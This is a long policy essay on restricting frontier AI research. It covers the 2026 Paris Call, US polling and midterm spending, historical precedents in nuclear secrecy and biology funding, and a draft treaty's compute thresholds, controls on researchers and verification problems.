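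President Emmanuel Macron of France then brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and on 9 November some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". In the full text, available in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format.

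Other passages are weaker. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them decide how much is appropriate. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information on serious incidents and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text does not limit what anyone may train or study. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

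The list of signatories is also incomplete. The Dutch government named nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, according to a message from Macron reported by dpa-AFX. Macron also wanted to make acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times reports that he wanted the framework in place by next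 year, with independent oversight.

In September Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the new attention was unlikely to change much at the UN in the short run. The bodies the UN created in 2025 will not be reviewed until 2027 or 2028. He has been right so far, because the main result of the Bridgetown summit was a request to begin talks. Ozone diplomacy also began with general promises, in the Vienna Convention of 1985, which required no cuts in CFCs. But the convention's parties included the main producers, whereas the Paris Call leaves out the two countries that matter most.

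### Voters and legislators

A government that ignores scientists may still listen to voters. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. About 80% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China.

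Public worry about AI is several years old. In 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours a more cautious approach. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but most people already wanted a slower pace three years before the midterms, and no federal limit followed.

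The wording of such polls also matters. In the institute's 2024 survey of 1,040 people, described in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over developing AI as fast as possible. But the question included a benefit of the careful approach, keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and no comparable benefit of speed, such as new medicines. The result therefore probably exaggerates how firmly people hold this view.

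These polls measure what voters think, and legislators may respond differently. Two experiments have tested what moves officials on other subjects. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen group of state legislators. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Telling mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes raised the chance that a municipality adopted such letters by 10 percentage points.

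Both results suggest that officials sometimes act on new information about voters or evidence, which is encouraging for campaigners. But a tax reminder is cheap, and no powerful industry opposes it. A legislator who learns that voters dislike AI may also hear from donors, employers and the Pentagon, and neither experiment tested the effect of such competing pressures.

Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

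| Group | Aim | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, funded partly by Anthropic and Amodei | Stricter regulation | Over $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future, backed by Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races in which its candidates were running still undecided |

The success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. In the most direct contest, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost the primary, but his defeat motivated supporters of regulation, and candidates who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado won seats in Congress.

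The campaign for limits also has supporters outside the technology field. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has support from trade unions, religious organisations, progressive Democrats and a conservative family-policy institute, as well as AI safety groups. Such a coalition is harder for either party to dismiss. But its members have different worries, and a union that wants to protect jobs might accept a law that does nothing about dangerous research.

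The election results raise the same difficulty. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, someone angry about electricity bills or a nearby data centre could give the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. No limit on AI research has made as much progress as the measures on data centres and energy, where voters passed more than 40 local restrictions on data centres and a federal bill on building permits and energy costs advanced in the Senate by 73 votes to 25.

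Some of the incoming majority want such limits. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", using the term for AI in general. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any federal law.

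Rob Wiblin, an advocate of stronger AI rules, estimated on an 80,000 Hours podcast that Democrats would hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republican senators would be enough if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

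Congress can do some things without the president's signature. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, leading House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. From January they will also be able to issue subpoenas. Investigations could force companies to disclose evidence that a later law or treaty would need. Proposals for the new Congress include independent audits before a model's release and liability for developers.

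### When the warning makes a race more likely

Anyone who warns a government that a technology could be catastrophic also tells it that the technology is powerful. Einstein and Szilard wanted protection from a German bomb, but the American programme continued after Germany surrendered. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin to urge work on a uranium bomb, partly because he had noticed that Western journals no longer printed papers on nuclear fission. Like Einstein and Szilard, he warned of a rival and encouraged a bomb programme.

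The earlier example of the AI slowdown shows how this can happen. A country slowing down alone had to cut the risk of catastrophe by 2.7 percentage points, mainly because it gave a rival an extra 5% chance of a dominance as bad as losing five years' output. Suppose a scientist then convinces the president that AI will be twice as powerful, so that the rival's dominance would be as bad as losing ten years' output. If the other figures stay the same, the slowdown now has to cut the risk by

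$$\frac{0.02 + 0.05 \times 10}{10} = 0.052$$

or 5.2 points. Unless the scientist has also added at least 2.5 points to the risk that the president thinks a slowdown would remove, the warning has made him less willing to slow down alone.

This extra disadvantage disappears if both countries slow down together, so Bohr was right to combine his warning with a proposal for joint control, even though the proposal failed. Campaigners can also choose which danger to emphasise. A system that nobody can control threatens its owner as much as anyone else, so a government has less reason to want it first than it would a system that would win a war. Amodei's case for pacing is mostly about loss of control, but politicians who hear it may still think mainly about systems that would win a war.

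### When the companies give the warning

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they gain or lose from the rules they recommend. Vox reported that in 2023 OpenAI said it wanted regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noticed that the company asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which would not have applied to the products it was already selling.

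Oweke made a similar complaint in 2026. He said the companies had been calling on governments to act together but had not taken part meaningfully in the UN's discussions of AI. Anthropic's record is also mixed, since it helped pay for the campaign for stricter laws in the same year that it dropped its own pledge to pause.

A warning can be true even when it serves the speaker's interests, and self-interest can also be a reason to oppose regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want development to continue at full speed, and both companies would lose sales or time in a slowdown. A government can reasonably give more weight to a warning that goes against the speaker's interests. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, saying that AI could kill all humans, and NDTV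 reported that he left before his equity had vested. This is good evidence that he believed his warning, but not that the warning was correct.

Officials can also look at whom a proposed rule would restrain. A company is more convincing when it supports a limit that would stop its own next model than when it supports an expensive licence. Independent testing would reduce the problem further, because governments would no longer have to rely on the companies' account of the danger.

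### Convincing the researchers

Governments also need the cooperation of the people they want to restrict. Researchers help write the definitions, they are often the first to notice a violation, and some can move abroad if they think a rule is foolish. The 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA research worked largely because biologists had proposed it themselves.

When researchers disagree, officials can more easily choose the advice they prefer. In July 1945 the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists on the use of the atomic bomb. 15% favoured using it in whatever way was militarily most effective, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, and 13% opposed any military use. Most therefore wanted some kind of warning first, but they did not agree on a single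 alternative to the advice Oppenheimer's panel had already given.

AI employees have more bargaining power than the scientists of 1945, who worked in secret for an army at war. Companies compete hard for them, so an employees' letter may influence a chief executive more than it influences a president. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, but he backed out when OpenAI's employees objected to the campaign against Bores. But a company that loses its most worried researchers can replace them with less worried ones.

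### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Many people think governments will restrict AI only after a disaster. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes a choice between changing the incentives of states and companies and waiting for a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, develop the argument in most detail. They think rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies make binding agreement nearly impossible at present. A crisis could change this by making the consequences of inaction too serious to accept, and it would weaken the people who usually block new rules.

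The Chatham House study that makes this argument examines three crises closely: the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which attackers used malicious software to lock computers around the world and demand payment, and COVID-19. It finds that the response to the crash succeeded because four conditions held at once. All the major economies suffered, capable institutions already existed, experts understood the cause, and a few officials had the authority to act. The table adds Chernobyl, which the study mentions more briefly, and two other shocks.

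| Shock | Who suffered | Institutions already in place | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Japan | None for nuclear weapons | A UN commission, which failed to agree on control |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The Soviet Union and much of Europe | International Atomic Energy Agency | Two conventions within five months, on warning and on assistance |
| Financial crash, 2007–08 | All major economies | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks |
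| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 computers in 100 countries | No international body with jurisdiction | Clearer norms but few new rules |
| COVID-19, 2019–22 | Every country, but unequally | World Health Organization, without powers of enforcement | A Pandemic Agreement with many gaps and non-binding provisions |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Mainly one company | National testing institutes and a UN panel | Voluntary declarations and a US–Chinese channel for reporting incidents |

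COVID-19 is the strongest evidence that a crisis is not enough to make governments respond adequately. The official death toll is more than seven million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Yet governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. The climate crisis has also failed to produce commitments that match its scale, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge.

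Hiroshima gives even less support to the hope that an AI disaster will bring restraint. Everyone could see what the weapon did, and the UN set up its atomic energy commission within six months. But only the United States had the bomb. It would not give up its weapons until controls were in place, the Soviet Union wanted the weapons gone first, and both continued their bomb programs. A shock that shows how powerful a technology is, and leaves one state ahead, can start the race that campaigners want to prevent.

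A crisis isn't always necessary either. Nixon gave up biological weapons without one, and no biological attack prompted the convention that followed in 1972. Governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The hole alarmed the public before the Montreal talks, but nobody had yet proved its cause, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later denied that it had driven the agreement. Even if he underestimated its effect, the hole was evidence of future danger, because the skin cancers it threatened to cause had not yet happened.

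The claim that only a crisis will bring agreement is therefore too strong. Wilkinson and colleagues claim more cautiously that lasting regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone", but their method can't establish how rarely, because they chose crises and asked what followed. Measuring how often foresight is enough would require starting from a list of agreements and counting those reached without a crisis. Nixon's decision and the ozone treaty suggest that foresight works best when governments lose little by accepting the limit. They would lose more by giving up frontier AI, so it may belong with the cases that need a shock.

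Chatham House published its study in March, so the break-in at Hugging Face in July offers a small test of its theory. Wiblin thinks the attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. This is an advocate's judgement, but the number of declarations that followed makes it plausible. The attack met few of the four conditions. It mainly hurt one company, experts disagreed about what it meant, and no international body had authority over it. Governments responded with meetings and voluntary promises, roughly as the theory would predict. Wiblin expects it would take another event at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him.

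Wiblin and Chatham House both advise writing the rules before the next shock. Chatham House wants governments to have treaty texts ready, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and to give their AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency. Wiblin warns that after a severe event most of the legislators involved will know little about AI, and some may want to punish the companies. He expects campaigners to unite behind a demand as simple as "ban superintelligence". A frightened legislature could pass such a law in days, so it matters a great deal whether anyone has already worked out which research the law should stop.

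## Which parts of research can be restricted

A law against dangerous research has to restrict something that officials can find. They can act on the journals that publish the research, the grants that fund it, the materials and equipment it needs, and the people who do it, but they can't remove an idea from someone's head. Governments and scientists have tried restricting most of these, and each restriction has failed to stop some of what it was meant to stop.

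### Publication

Months before he drafted the letter to Roosevelt, Leo Szilard tried to keep the physics behind it secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the events from letters and interviews. As early as 1935, Szilard had suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy in science and thought his chain reaction would never work, and they were right about the version he then had in mind.

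The discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938 made the question urgent. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases new neutrons and two of them go on to split other nuclei, the number of splits doubles every round. In the eightieth round it would reach

$$2^{80} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

and the total by then would be roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. A bomb was therefore possible only if each split released enough neutrons. Few laboratories could measure this, and only two were then doing so. Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie led a group in Paris.

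On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop. No cable had come by March, when Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers.

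Szilard's friends then proposed a more detailed plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

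Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he thought nuclear power stations were much closer than bombs. His group needed to publish first to attract money, and it doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented promise that seemed to come from two refugees. It also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*. In both accounts, he thought the Americans were already publishing.

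On 22 April *Nature* printed the Paris group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began official research. The paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. The Paris group's refusal had therefore defeated an agreement that almost everyone else had accepted, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

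The war changed scientists' minds about secrecy. Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after September 1939, but the United States was still neutral, and its government let physicists decide whether to publish. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for use in a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he gave way when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request.

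German scientists later measured carbon and got the wrong answer. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is plausible, although Germany would still have lacked the money and factories for a bomb.

Other results were published because their authors did not understand their implications. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a way of making neptunium, not realising it was a step towards plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded American journals to send him potentially sensitive papers before printing them. His committee circulated each paper among its members, advised the editor, and promised authors they would eventually get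 credit with the original date. The system was voluntary, and within a few weeks it had stopped open publication of important American fission research. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* calls it very successful.

The secrecy was easy to notice. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. The silence helped prompt Georgy Flyorov's 1942 letter to Stalin. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published on fission for two years, and concluded that those countries were building bombs.

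Flyorov probably didn't start the Soviet programme alone. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, Stalin acted because of both his scientists and intelligence reports on the British and American work. Flyorov had still learned from the absence of published papers which field mattered, although he could not learn the figure for carbon. A government that wants to hide its interest in a subject might do better to withhold a few crucial results and let the rest be published.

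After the war the United States gave nuclear secrecy a legal basis. In April 1946 the army told the *Physical Review* that it wanted to release whatever it safely could (APS News, 2024). But the Atomic Energy Act of that year made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment it was produced, even by scientists outside government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule.

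The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would likewise forbid publishing the research it prohibits. In AI, however, a company can keep a method secret and still use it to build a more capable model.

### Money

Funders can prevent research by refusing to pay for it. They need few inspectors at first, because scientists must describe their plans when they apply for money. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals.

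The United States also funds research in other countries, so its rules apply to foreign laboratories that want American grants. NIH funded Fouchier's ferret experiments in Rotterdam as well as Kawaoka's work in Wisconsin.

A broader American review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries where the government considered oversight inadequate. It also suspended such funding elsewhere until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. That summer NIH suspended dozens of studies of dangerous microbes.

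The new policy appeared in July 2026, about ten months late. For more than a year, scientists had to decide whether their work was dangerous without knowing how the final rules would define it. A long interim ban like this can stop harmless work, because a cautious university will avoid anything officials might later call dangerous.

The best measurement of what a funding limit does comes from stem cell research. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for existing cell lines, though they could still create new ones with private money. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern studied the effects in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012).

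To estimate how much stem-cell research Americans would have done without the policy, they compared the field with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was also a young and promising field, but the policy did not affect it. They counted later papers that cited the main early work in each field, and compared American papers with foreign ones before and after 2001.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose American papers on RNA interference doubled after 2001, while American stem-cell papers rose from 100 to 130. If stem-cell research would otherwise have doubled too, it should have reached 200 papers, so it fell short by

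$$\frac{200-130}{200} = 35\%$$

even though it grew. Comparing American scientists with foreign ones helps to remove differences between the fields that have nothing to do with the policy.

Furman, Murray and Stern found that American stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the field then recovered. Scientists at elite American universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery, presumably because they could find other funding or work with cell lines abroad. In 2004 California's voters also approved $3 billion for stem-cell research.

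The estimate depends on RNA interference being a fair comparison. Laboratories adopted it very quickly as a general tool, so it may have set too high a standard, though the comparison with foreign scientists reduces this problem. The funding limit slowed the whole field for about two years, and after that it mainly affected scientists who had no other source of money. A two-year delay in dangerous research could be long enough to prepare a vaccine or write a law, but a funding limit alone would be a poor way to stop the work permanently.

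Withholding government funding would do even less in AI, because the leading companies pay for their research with money from customers and investors. A government would have to make the research itself illegal. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects private investment to shrink under such a ban, since investors would face legal penalties as well as financial losses.

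### Materials

Some experiments need a material that only certain suppliers can provide. In biology, the most important example is synthetic DNA. A scientist sends a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Many companies first screen the order with software that compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

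Screening interferes very little with ordinary research because most orders match nothing dangerous, but people can evade it. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Each fragment was harmless alone, but someone with the right skills could have joined such fragments. A customer can also divide an order between suppliers, so that none sees the whole sequence, or buy a machine that makes DNA.

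American rules on screening DNA orders have been weak and unsettled. In 2024 the White House published a framework that required scientists with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screened their orders. It initially covered sequences of at least 200 units. From October 2026 it was meant to cover sequences as short as 50, to make it harder to build a virus from small pieces. The executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed that deadline, and at the end of 2025 still no federal law required every seller to screen.

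A rule that binds buyers with federal grants gives companies a good reason to screen, since they want those customers. But a company that sells mainly to other buyers can ignore the rule, and those buyers may be the ones who most need checking. A law covering every seller would close this gap within one country, but not abroad.

AI research also needs a kind of material, training data. This data is hard to control because people can copy it at almost no cost, while computer chips are much easier to control.

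### Equipment

The draft treaty limits AI mainly through compute because the most advanced AI chips are expensive, specialised and difficult to make. The treaty's drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose guide, the *Summary*, explains the limits in terms of the H100, an Nvidia chip three to ten times as powerful as most consumer hardware.

The treaty would prohibit new training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than $10^{23}$. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the $10^{24}$ limit by mid-2025. People have downloaded many of these models, so governments could not take them back, but governments could try to prevent major improvements.

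To get approval for a training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, developers would submit their code, data and an estimate of the compute needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could stop a run if the model began to show worrying abilities. It could also allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

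Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The number also fits the training limits. An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, and if it achieves half of that in practice, 16 of them reach the approval threshold in

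$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 2 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 625{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about a week. Reaching the prohibited level would take them about two years. People could therefore break the approval rule with unmonitored chips, but they would need a lot of patience to train a prohibited model.

Like any fixed threshold, this two-year margin would shrink as training methods improved. Historical estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 could do before:

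$$3^{2.5} \approx 16$$

Ordinary home computers would catch up one to two years later. Inspectors would then have to monitor private homes, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress could also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design most language models now use, saved as much compute as nearly two years of average progress.

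### Ideas

For this reason the draft treaty also restricts research on training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs. It restricts research on spreading training across many places, which would help people avoid inspection, and on more powerful or efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

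An international office would divide restricted research into two categories, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue with controlled research if they let their government and the office monitor it. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research, and nobody could fund it, teach it or provide chips for it. The office could move research from one category to the other as the field changed, though the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

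This flexibility is necessary because nobody can list future discoveries, but it makes it hard to predict how the law will apply. A scientist might have to ask the office whether an improvement counted as dramatic before knowing how large it was. DeepSeek's training method would probably have been prohibited or controlled, because it made a general-purpose model much better at reasoning. The same might be true of a method that someone developed for medicine and later found to be generally useful.

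Governments could avoid these judgements if limits on compute also stopped people from discovering better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested whether they would. Barnett, who later helped to draft the treaty, identified 36 innovations used in the main stage of training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then estimated how much compute had been used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them.

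| Innovation | What it does | Operations used | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Divides text into common fragments | $9 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Lets a model relate every part of a text to the others | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.09 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Performs a central step of the transformer faster | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 2.5 |

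About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. The transformer, one of the most important, was developed on a machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Capping total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half of the innovations.

The draft treaty would allow many such experiments. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could perform $10^{21}$ operations in about 17 hours, so their owner could run roughly 500 experiments of that size in a year. Each would be well below the level at which the treaty requires approval. This strongly suggests that compute limits alone would not stop the search for better methods.

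Barnett also found that experiments were getting larger. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If this continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use $10^{24}$ operations and about 1,000 H100s, far more than the treaty would allow without monitoring. But researchers tend to use whatever compute they have, so they may need less than the trend suggests. Barnett expects that under a strict limit they would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for methods suited to small systems.

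His figures could also be too low. They leave out unpublished failed experiments, earlier research that an innovation relied on, and later tests at larger scale. He could not examine the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he excluded reasoning methods like DeepSeek's because developers apply them after the main stage of training.

The later tests matter most, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two leading Google researchers, who have made this point, and a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. If one in ten ideas that work in a small model also works in a large one, a group with 50 such ideas has about five good ones but can't tell which. The group would need many more chips to find out,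 and that would make it easier to detect.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to argue that better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train the model, while Meta used about 31 million hours on better chips for a comparable version of Llama. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which also excludes the company's earlier experiments. The comparison therefore shows how much compute the new methods saved, but not how much DeepSeek used to find them.

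Nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of compute would slow AI research as a whole. The available evidence suggests that people could still discover many methods with a few chips but would struggle to find out which ones work in the largest models. Limits on equipment would therefore slow this research without stopping it. A government that wanted to stop it would also need to prohibit ideas, and those prohibitions are difficult to define.

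### People

A rule can also apply to the people with the necessary skills, for example by requiring a licence or threatening punishment. This is practical only if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues collected estimates for several groups:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model | Fewer than 150 |
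| Researchers at the leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

They reached 5,000 by adding up the contributors named in reports on six models (2,708) and allowing for companies that publish no such lists. The estimate is rough, but a government could keep track of the whole group even if the true number were several times higher. Scher thinks the number of people relevant to a ban is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands.

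Under the draft treaty, each country would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers in related fields and punish those who broke them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and monitor where they worked. Governments could also offer researchers other jobs. In 1994 several countries set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

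Many people would probably obey a ban simply because it was the law. Scher guesses informally that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. On the most optimistic assumption, that progress would fall in proportion to effort, it would take 25 years at 10% of the effort for one chip to match 16, instead of two and a half. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the most determined researchers might also be among the best, and a secret government project could protect its staff from prosecution.

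A ban on research is hardest to enforce against a small group with a new approach. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop an alternative to current methods. A government that watched every employee of the large companies would miss these researchers if they had never worked there.

The approach also depends on humans doing the research. Anyone with enough hardware can copy an AI system thousands of times, and the threat of losing a career or going to prison doesn't deter the copies. Scher expects that by the time an international agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. Even a government that knew every human expert in the country could then miss most of the research.

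AI systems that do research would be easier to supervise than human researchers in one way, because recording everything a program does raises fewer objections than recording everything a person does. They also need chips to run on, so governments could go back to controlling equipment. But governments would have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones. The draft treaty concentrates on training because its drafters judged in August 2025 that existing systems were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence research by themselves. Controls on large computing centres would not cover a system that could do such research on a home computer. Scher therefore includes preventing the development and spread of such systems among the measures a ban would need.

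## How compliance with a research ban could be checked

Any government that stops dangerous research will want to know whether others have too. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments mostly take one another's word, while under the Chemical Weapons Convention they admit inspectors. Both treaties allow most research, so a research ban would be harder to check than either of them, but secret programmes have tested both.

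### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union helped draft the biological convention and ratified it in 1975. By then it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products but secretly developed biological weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 employees and that the whole Soviet programme, including the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000.

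The Biological Weapons Convention gave other governments little help in detecting the Soviet programme. They could ask Moscow for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The best early clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Matthew Meselson, who had argued against the American biological weapons programme ten years earlier, long thought the meat story plausible. It was only after Russia let his team visit in 1992 that they confirmed the anthrax had spread through the air.

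Biopreparat was exposed in October 1989, about 15 years after it began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts denied everything and limited what they could see. A senior witness had been enough to expose the programme, but the matter was not settled until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

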